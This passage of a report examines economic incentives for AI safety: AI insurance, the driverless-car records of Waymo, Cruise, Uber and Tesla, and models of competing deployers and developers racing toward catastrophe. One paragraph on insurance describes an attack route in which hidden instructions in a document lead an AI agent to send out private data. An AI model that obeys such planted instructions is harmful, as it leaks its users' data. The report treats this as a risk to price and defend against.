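| Coalition | Response to deepfakes, which are faked recordings or images | Announced in December 2025 |
| HSB | AI liability for small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |

HSB, now part of Munich Re, has moved from boilers to AI. Cincinnati Financial, which also inspects boilers, appears among the insurers that have filed AI exclusions.

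Leung and colleagues checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. Where they found a public position, 53% of the combinations were covered, 27% were uncertain and 20% were excluded. They treat 53% as an upper limit because they often had only insurers' public descriptions, not the contracts. The figure also counts a new specialist policy the same as an exclusion that may affect thousands of ordinary policies, so it does not measure the share of AI losses that insurers cover.

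The number of AI insurance products also does not show how much cover firms buy. The published limits suggest that the policies are modest. A limit of $25 million or $50 million is substantial for a small deployer, but airlines and nuclear operators can buy cover in the low billions.

Some policies come with outside checks. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1. Insurers that cover employment claims, such as discrimination in hiring, have begun to ask for documented controls against bias. These requirements resemble boiler inspection, but a document about bias controls is weaker evidence than a test of whom the system rejects.

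It also matters who pays when an inspector is wrong. Hartford paid for the explosions its inspectors failed to prevent. Armilla and AIUC are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers pay the claims. An agent that earns a commission on each sale has less reason to refuse a risky customer, unless its pay also depends on later claims.

### When an insurer makes its customers safer

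Insurers sometimes reduce accidents. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. In other cases insurance has made things worse, and Trout tries to explain the difference.

An insurer first has to measure the risk and know what would reduce it. A boiler inspector could look for corrosion, but cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures work best, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), though they have sent customers increasingly detailed questionnaires. AI poses the same difficulty, and an AI system may also change after the inspection, when its supplier updates the model or its users give it new work.

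Some dangerous arrangements are easier to see, such as an AI agent that can read private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can send messages outside the firm. Such an agent is especially exposed to data theft because an attacker can hide instructions in a document and have the agent send out private data. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this route. An insurer could require that before offering cover, much as an inspector could require a working safety valve. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that appeared to price this risk directly.

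An insurer that sets premiums by size and industry charges careful and careless firms of the same kind the same amount, so the premium gives neither a reason to improve. But it still makes risky uses of AI more expensive, and Trout argues that firms would then use less AI where the danger is high.

Claims data were scarce for boilers as well. Fitch thinks Hartford's founders set their first rates mostly by judgement. Each policy covered a small sum, which limited their losses, and boilers exploded often, so they soon learned from claims. Insurers can take the same approach to routine AI errors, and Trout expects them to offer small limits and wait for data. Waiting won't give them enough data to price a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years.

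Insurers also need losses that don't all arrive together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from AI in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims and will very rarely receive more than 20, so $20 million in premiums is nearly always enough. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs every firm $1 million. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer receives $1 billion in claims in one year out of 100, on average, and none in the others.

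Several boilers sometimes burst together, as 36 did at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but an explosion in one town did not set off boilers across the country. With AI, many firms depend on a few model providers, so one provider's failure could affect many insured firms at once. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers the combined losses from such a failure. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a faulty AI vision system passes thousands of defective products and one error leads to thousands of claims.

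Finally, the firm has to be liable for the harm. A boiler explosion wrecked the owner's own property, so the owner had reason to buy protection even before liability law became stricter. AI often harms outsiders, such as a rejected job applicant who never learns why. If courts can't trace the harm to a firm, neither the firm nor its insurer will pay much to prevent it.

Liability can also encourage insurers to reduce claims by making accidents harder to prove rather than by preventing them. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information about security failures. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. The firm then gains less from legal manoeuvres and more from improving safety.

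| Condition | Factory boilers | AI in ordinary firms | Catastrophes from the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector can measure the risk | Largely | For some faults | Hardly |
| Claims provide enough data | After some years | Possibly soon, for common errors | No |
| Losses come separately | Mostly | Not if many firms share a faulty model | No |
| The firm has to pay for the harm | Partly, and more so over time | Depends on the law and the victim's evidence | Only up to what the firm owns |

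Insurance therefore seems most likely to work like boiler inspection for common, visible errors in ordinary business. Trout argues that it has the most to add for catastrophes, because customers and reputation already push firms to avoid smaller product faults. If both are right, insurance could help most with the risks that insurers are least able to price.

### Whether the insurers and auditors take the gain

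If every deployer can buy good oversight, the extra profit could move to the companies that sell it. An insurer's customers all send it the failure records that Catalini and colleagues consider highly valuable, so it could learn more about AI failures than any single customer. It could also keep that knowledge private and charge for it.

This has hardly happened so far. Leung and colleagues describe a market in which insurers specialise in different problems, such as false statements by AI, copyright claims or deepfakes. An insurer also can't keep all the gains from making a customer safer, because a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium the following year. This keeps profits down but also weakens the insurer's reason to invest in safety.

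Buyers may not benefit equally. Trout reports from conversations in the industry that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million and offer standard terms on smaller ones. Armilla's and AIUC's limits are both below that level. If AI insurance follows this pattern, large firms will get detailed advice, while small firms will only fill out a questionnaire. Boiler insurance avoided some of this inequality because inspectors also visited small plants.

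For the most advanced AI, Trout recommends concentrating insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover for nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. A single insurer can justify paying for this work because no competitor can take the benefit. Trout proposes that the law require a few leading AI developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and bar each from using an insurance company that it alone owns. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide cover above roughly $500 million.

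The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could require insurers to provide the cover jointly. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, so no outside insurer could take the gain from better safety. But its members would be the leading AI developers, which are already few. They could set terms that suit themselves and make entry expensive for a newcomer that needed its cover to operate.

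A monopoly insurer might also prefer low safety standards. Where courts judge negligence by industry norms, a new safety measure can become a requirement for every firm, and the insurer pays when one fails to meet it. Trout acknowledges this risk and sees it as another argument for strict liability.

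## Waymo and Cruise: safety and market success in driverless cars

Insurance is one way to make a firm pay for the harm its AI does. Losing customers or permits can have a similar effect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that such pressures will lead firms to keep control of their AI, and they use driverless cars as their case study.

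Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people to spend more and more of their working time controlling it. They think market forces will drive this change, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". In terms of the return test, they are saying that AI without oversight usually loses money, as it did for the firm in the first worked example.

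Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets don't always work this way. Their essay lists industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including meatpacking, mining and the steamboats discussed in the last section. Those companies could pass the cost of accidents on to others, and customers could not easily judge how safe the companies were. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies stop competing in this way once regulation makes them bear the cost.

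Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that have worked on driverless cars: Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla. Waymo took the most cautious approach, had the best safety results, and leads the market. Cruise and Uber were less careful, and both are out of the business. Narayanan and Kapoor write of safety and market success: "We think that these correlations are causal."

### The record of four companies

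In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The agency also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. Managers could review drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. In December 2020 Uber transferred its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

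General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, having at first failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. GM stopped funding the robotaxi project in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

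Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public, in Phoenix, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. It has grown much faster since then, and now operates in 15 American cities. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

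Tesla first sold a driver-assistance system that customers had to supervise, and critics have often accused it of using them as testers. Its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. The next day the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it was evaluating the launch, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*. The review covers the data Tesla used to self-certify the vehicle, Holt (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*.

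### Who produced the safety figures

The best independent evidence on Waymo is the IIHS study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report minor crashes that ordinary drivers often don't, so the researchers counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, compared with about 4 per million for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

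Waymo released more recent figures in September 2026. It said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. IIHS found an 81% reduction for the earlier period, which makes Waymo's figure more credible, but both calculations rely on Waymo's count of its own miles.

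No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not tell whether that was many or few for the distance they drove. The view that Cruise was less safe than Waymo is therefore based on particular incidents and the DMV's judgement, not on a comparison of crash rates.

There is even less evidence on Tesla. In July 2026 the company reported 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rate in the IIHS study, a driver would average about 1.5 police-reportable crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in five, so even a perfect record could be luck.

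Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives a less favorable figure of eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. This figure is also hard to interpret without the mileage, and some of the crashes may have been trivial. In the IIHS data, only 22% of the crashes companies reported were serious enough for a typical driver to call the police.

| Claim | Who produced it | Main weakness |
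|---|---|---|
| Waymo: 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | IIHS, using Waymo's mileage | Ends in 2024 |
| Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo | The company is assessing itself |
| Tesla: no notable incidents in 380,000 miles | Tesla | Too few miles, and Tesla decides what is notable |
| Tesla Cybercab: eight crashes in two months | Electrek, a news site | No mileage |

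### Waymo's trouble on the freeways

Waymo's record has become more mixed since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. It filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such cases, and began returning to freeways in late July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

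The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed part of Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Before the cars may return, Waymo must show that they can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

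Waymo then filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo finished that software update by 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The company says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents.

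NHTSA is also investigating an earlier update meant to make Waymo's cars wait behind stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the illegal passes came after Waymo said the update was in place. The company seems to have believed twice that it had fixed a fault when it had not. A firm can have an excellent average crash rate and still be poor at confirming that a particular fix works.

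These events fit the market-reward argument in one respect. The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It may have feared for its reputation or expected other regulators to follow.

### Whether safety caused the success

Four companies are too few for a correlation to prove much. If safety had no effect on success, the safest of the four would still be the most successful one time in four. Tesla's result is still open, so only three can be compared.

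The order of events at Cruise is better evidence. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo had the same permission to carry paying passengers in the same city. By the end of October, after one accident and a dispute over what Cruise had disclosed about it, only Waymo still had that permission. Cruise lost more than a year, during which Waymo gained riders and experience. But when GM gave up on robotaxis, it blamed the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. The accident probably made both problems worse, but GM might have made the same decision a few years later without it.

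Uber's case is less clear. It kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after the death in Tempe. It disposed of the unit during the pandemic, when demand for rides had fallen and the company was also cutting its losses elsewhere.

Money could explain both Waymo's safety and its survival. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the division would lose as much in about 15 months as GM spent on Cruise in eight years. An owner that can bear such losses can also afford to test for longer before opening in a new city. Outside backers also put in much of a $16 billion funding round in February and lent Waymo $5 billion in October.

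Whether Waymo counts as a market success depends on how success is measured. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February, and it has more riders than its American rivals, but there is no sign yet of a profit. Its return is still a forecast, so Waymo cannot yet pass the return test.

Most of the visible punishment came from regulators. The victims in Tempe and San Francisco were pedestrians, not passengers, so the harm fell largely on people outside the service and customers had little reason to switch. Waymo's riders did not abandon it after the May pause either. California regulators' data show a record 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

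Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation in this industry as "small but helpful", but they also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. This suggests that the role of regulation was more than small. Regulators wrote few detailed rules, but they could still influence companies because they had the power to close them. The case is therefore better evidence about markets where companies need permission to operate than about markets in general.

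### Better driving or better oversight

Waymo may also be safer simply because its software drives better. A car that detects pedestrians earlier has fewer accidents, whether or not anyone at the company checks its work. In that case, Waymo's success would show that better products beat worse ones, but it would be little evidence about the effects of oversight.

Safety and market success are hard to separate because each improves the other. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loop in which better technology lets cars drive in more realistic conditions, producing better data that improves the technology further. The loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. A company that can show its cars are safe gets to drive more miles and learns faster. Oversight therefore raises the return on the technology by keeping the loop running, whereas Cruise's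 loop stopped when the company lost its permits.

Uber's accident is the clearest sign that oversight matters separately from the quality of the software. Its software was bad at recognising pedestrians, but the company knew it was unfinished and had put a driver in the car for that reason. The driver stopped watching the road, and managers seldom checked that drivers were paying attention. With the same software, an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. Bastani and Cachon's work on reviewers predicts this failure, in which the checker rarely has anything to do and the employer pays for attention it does not get.

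There is no comparable evidence for Waymo. Getting it would require comparing cars that run the same software under stricter and looser release rules, and only Waymo could run that experiment.

### Why social media went the other way

Narayanan and Kapoor offer their own counterexample, the AI algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Critics have blamed these algorithms for many social ills. Competition seems to have made things worse, as TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. The companies arguably gave safety too little weight, and regulators were slow to act.

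Narayanan and Kapoor see two differences between transport and social media. When a car hits someone, it is fairly easy to tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about whether social media plays any part in teenage depression. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility either.

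The first worked example shows how much traceability matters. In that example, a $5 check was worth making only if each error cost the firm at least $125. Suppose each error does $600 of harm, and the firm pays for it only when someone traces the error to the firm. Checking is worthwhile if people trace at least 21% of errors ($125 divided by $600). If they trace one error in ten, checking is worthwhile only if the firm pays at least $1,250 for each traced error, about twice the harm. If they trace one in a hundred, the firm would have to pay at least $12,500 for each.

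A permit suspension can be a penalty of this size, since it can cost a company far more than the harm from any one accident. But a penalty that could end the business also gives the company a strong reason to hide its failures, as the DMV accused Cruise of doing. Large penalties therefore work only if someone outside the company can find out what happened.

The market, backed by regulators, rewards firms for controlling their AI when failures are visible, can be traced to a firm, and cost that firm money. Uses of AI differ widely on all three conditions.

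| Failure | Visible? | Traceable to the firm? | Costly to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car hits a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes, through lawsuits and permits |
| A driverless car enters a closed lane and hurts nobody | Often, on video | Yes | Mainly if a regulator acts |
| A social media feed harms a user's mental health | Slowly | With great difficulty | Only if courts or regulators accept disputed evidence |
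| A hiring tool rejects a good applicant | Rarely | Rarely | Seldom |

Even with cars, visibility has depended on reporting rules. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and NHTSA has required similar reports since 2021. Without those rules, the public would know about few accidents except those that somebody filmed. IIHS says the current system is still inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, mainly because companies do not have to report their mileage. Under its 2026 rules, California will collect more data and can restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars enter emergency zones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

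The argument also applies only to accidents, since criminals have no customers or permits to lose. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who uses AI to attack others does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

### How few firms remain

The American robotaxi market is highly concentrated. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold a permit to test self-driving cars in California with a driver on board, down from a peak of 58, and six have received a permit to test without a driver. The paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, which allows a company to serve the public. Waymo gives roughly 357,000 rides a week in the state.

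Oversight could help keep the market that way, because a large fleet can test a fix much faster than a small one. Suppose a car wrongly enters a closed lane once in every million freeway miles, and the company installs an update. By the statistical rule that Lijo used for audits, the company needs about three million miles without a repeat to be 95% confident that the new rate is lower than the old one. That takes three weeks for a company whose cars drive a million freeway miles a week, but nearly six years for a newcomer whose cars drive 10,000. Simulation and closed test tracks can shorten the wait for both, but the newcomer has fewer real incidents to build simulations from.

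The Waymo and Cruise case is the best support so far for Catalini and colleagues' prediction that records of past failures will protect established firms. A rival cannot rent Waymo's years of driving data, so Waymo's oversight largely passes the test of being hard to copy. Public crash reports reveal some of what Waymo has learned, but not the sensor recordings or the reasons for each repair.

Other causes of concentration are at least as plausible. Building a fleet and mapping cities takes billions of dollars whether or not a company is careful, and many of the 22 lost test permits may have belonged to companies that ran out of money. The market could also open up again, since Tesla is already carrying passengers in Texas and Amazon's Zoox has driverless cars on the road.

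Waymo does not yet pass the capture test either. Its cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, and Alphabet and outside investors have so far paid for the service's growth. If Tesla or Zoox becomes a strong competitor, riders may get much of the gain through lower fares. Otherwise, Waymo could raise its prices and recover its losses.

Concentration could also weaken the discipline that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They acknowledge that market punishment is little comfort if a company is so large that its failure would do enormous damage before the market could punish it. A milder version of this problem could arise with robotaxis. When California suspended Cruise in 2023, San Francisco still had Waymo, taxis, and Uber and Lyft drivers. If one company's cars had replaced most of these, suspending its fleet would have left many people without a ride.

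## Models of competing suppliers: when rivalry raises or lowers safety spending

Waymo and Cruise competed in the same city under the same rules, and one was more careful than the other, so we cannot tell from their history whether competition itself makes companies careful. Economic models can isolate the effect of competition, but their results differ on whether it raises or lowers safety. In some, rivals spend more on safety than they would if they could agree on a budget, while in others they take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

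The models' results differ mostly because they describe different situations. One group covers ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer to a customer, that cost the company using the AI money. The other covers races in which AI developers compete for a prize that favours early arrivals, and their haste can cause a disaster that ruins them all.

### Ordinary errors that cost the deployer money

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that supplies several competing deployers. Tsoy's illustration is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

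1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safe.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and customers' demand sets the prices.

A deployer's cost of producing one unit is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The deployer collects an amount k of safety data and the provider collects n, with the model's basic safety counted as 1. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit the deployer's task less well than the deployer's own. The sum in brackets is the effective amount of data. In the unit cost, b is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, a is all other costs, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grow. With a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and β = 0.5, a deployer with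 one unit of effective data has a unit cost of 0.5. Four units lower the cost to 0.4 and sixteen lower it to 0.35, so each additional unit of data saves less.

Lower costs raise a deployer's profit and reduce its rivals'. For two deployers in a market of size 1, Tsoy's formula for the profit of firm 1, before its spending on safety, is

profit = [(2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / (4 − γ²)]²

where γ measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for the other's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Any fee that the provider charges per use counts as part of c. With γ at 0.5 and both costs at 0.5, the expression in square brackets is 0.75/3.75 = 0.2, so each firm earns 0.040.

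| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Firm 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a unit cost of 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 50% |
| Firm 1 cuts its cost to 0.4 through safety work | 0.064 | 0.035 | 65% |
| Both cut their cost to 0.4 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 50% |

If firm 2 copies the safety work, both firms still earn more than they did at the start, but neither has an advantage. Safety work therefore concentrates profit only while the rival cannot match it. The advantage is larger when the products are more alike. With γ at 0.9, if only one firm cut its cost, it would take 73% of the profit instead of 65%.

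In the earlier example of a $5 check that anyone could buy, competition passed the whole gain on to customers. Tsoy's deployers keep part of it because their products differ and each firm limits its output to keep prices up.

With the same numbers, competing deployers can spend more on safety than is best for them as a group. Suppose a firm must spend 0.020 on the work that cuts its cost to 0.4. Before subtracting that expense, the firm gains 0.024 if its rival does nothing and 0.023 if its rival has already done the work, so each firm goes ahead. But when both do the work, each gains only 0.018, which is less than it spent, and ends up slightly worse off than at the start. This happens because part of the gain each firm expected was business taken from the other, and that part cancels out when both do the work.

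Customers gain 0.026 from this because the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64, while the two firms together lose only 0.005. Tsoy proves that deployers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, but that is a low standard because it ignores the benefit to customers. If γ and β are both 0.5, two deployers that collect their own data gather about 21% more than would maximise their joint profit, but about 17% less than would be best for firms and customers together. At that value of γ, competition pushes investment above what is best for both groups together only if there are at least eight deployers.

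In Tsoy's model, rivalry raises safety spending above what the same firms would agree on, but adding firms to the market can lower how much each one spends. With the same values, each of eight deployers would end up with about 36% less safety data than each of two, because a firm in a more crowded market sells less and so gains less from a saving on each unit.

### Why the provider may invest too little

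In Tsoy's main model, the provider pays nothing when its AI causes an accident. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer AI, but it receives only part of what the safety is worth to them.

Suppose a safety improvement would be worth $1 million to each of ten deployers and would cost the provider $6 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of the gain, it would collect only $5 million, so it does not make the improvement. The deployers would be willing to pay the $6 million between them, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has made its decision. With 13 deployers, the provider would collect $6.5 million and go ahead. Because a provider's safety work helps all its customers, its incentive to do that work grows with the number of customers, and with enough of them it may do all the safety work itself.

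Tsoy finds only that the provider *may* invest too little, because fierce competition between deployers pushes its investment up. Each deployer will pay extra for safety that lets it take business from the others, even though the industry as a whole gains less. The provider also invests more when it charges a flat subscription, because it earns more that way than by charging per use, which discourages use.

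If the law only moves part of the deployers' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider raises its fee to match and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability on top of the old raises safety investment if more data could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the AI less profitable for everyone.

Tsoy also argues that competition between several providers would lower their fees without changing the amount of safety investment, provided that deployers find it costly to switch. Deployers would then keep more of the gain. These results are all theoretical. Tsoy assumes similar firms and fairly small changes in cost, has no data on real companies, and leaves out catastrophes.

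### A race with a shared disaster

The race models deal with catastrophes. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, AI developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

A simple example with invented numbers follows the same logic. Two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty developer beats a careful one nine times out of ten. If a hasty developer wins, there is a 20% chance that a disaster destroys the prize. The table shows each developer's expected earnings.

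| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 10 |
| Developer is hasty | 72 | 40 |

Each developer does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so both are hasty and expect 40, although each would get 50 if both were careful. If one alone spent more on safety, it would only lose the prize to the other.

A greater danger can change this. Once the chance of disaster exceeds 44%, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful. If its rival is hasty, it does better to be hasty too until the chance reaches 80%. Between those two figures, mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. These thresholds count only the developers' own losses, so adding a loss of 10,000 to the rest of the world would not change any number in the table.

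### Stopping when a rival can see it

In a race that lasts for years, developers can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

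A firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from further development against the chance of losing everything. If another month of development would add 5% to profit and carry a 3% risk of disaster, the firm continues. If the monthly risk exceeds 5%, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this point if each can see the other stop. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. Competition still takes them further than a firm without a serious rival might go. In one example, where firms divide a market according to their technology, two equal rivals could continue until time 3.5, while a firm whose rival never started would stop at about 1.9.

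Stopping is worse for a firm the longer its rival takes to notice, because until then the firm loses ground and remains exposed to the disaster. If noticing takes long enough, both firms may race until the disaster happens, even though each would prefer that both stop. In a numerical example with a severe risk, this can happen only if a firm takes, on average, more than 15 times as long to discover that its rival has stopped as the race takes to cause a disaster.

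That result assumes each firm is sure its rival will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may keep racing whatever happens. If this fear is strong, every equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm wants to change on its own) is a race to disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. If it is weak, sensible firms will probably stop.

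Faster news can at first make firms less willing to stop, because each can wait for proof that its rival has stopped. In the example, suppose that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is sensible, and that a race takes one unit of time, on average, to cause a disaster. If news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, both firms can still agree to stop at once. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof is too tempting and neither firm stops. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and rely on a quick response.

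### Slowing down until safety catches up

Real developers can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this and adds a safety limit that rises steadily as researchers and institutions learn. Risk is zero while the leading firm stays within the limit and grows as the firm moves further beyond it. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the limit rises.

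The result depends on four quantities. Safety progresses at speed g, a fraction of full development speed. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β. The effective hazard, h, measures how dangerous racing is.

| Danger of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| h between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
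| h above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

A firm that races gains extra speed of 1 − g. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at a net rate of α − β per unit of extra progress, and both prefer to race if the danger is smaller than this gain. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full α, so it takes a greater danger to make a firm slow down alone. The range between these two levels of danger corresponds to the 44% to 80% range in the example of careful and hasty developers.

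With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms slow down for much smaller dangers. Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, but it also reduces what a firm can gain by racing instead of pacing, and the second effect is stronger. Patient firms also slow down more readily, because they care more about the greater dangers that come later in a race.

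Pacing can require the leader to wait while the other firm catches up. A leader already far beyond the safety limit may refuse, because it would lose too much profit by waiting and would be exposed to the disaster in the meantime.

Secret progress makes pacing harder. A developer's internal models are usually ahead of its released ones, so it can build a lead before anyone reacts. In the example with g at 0.5, suppose h is a constant 0.9 and the firms discount future profit at a rate of 3 per unit of time. Pacing then breaks down once a firm could secretly build a lead that raises its profit by about 84%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could prevent this by revealing progress before release. A firm might welcome this scrutiny because its rivals would then have less reason to race.

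### Putting numbers on the race

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition could matter in an assumed scenario where three developers advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the stakes of all three.

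| | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The results are the differences between the row for racing developers and the other rows, because the racing row follows from chosen inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the prize's sensitivity to speed so that racing developers would choose to spend 50%.

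Those differences come from the price each developer puts on delay. A racing developer accepts another month only if the month reduces the cumulative risk by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the prize's sensitivity to speed and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is only 0.25%, because a delay that applies to everyone costs nobody the prize. Of the 8 percentage points between them, 7.5 come from the fear of losing the prize. The other 0.5 arises because each developer counts only its own third of the danger it creates.

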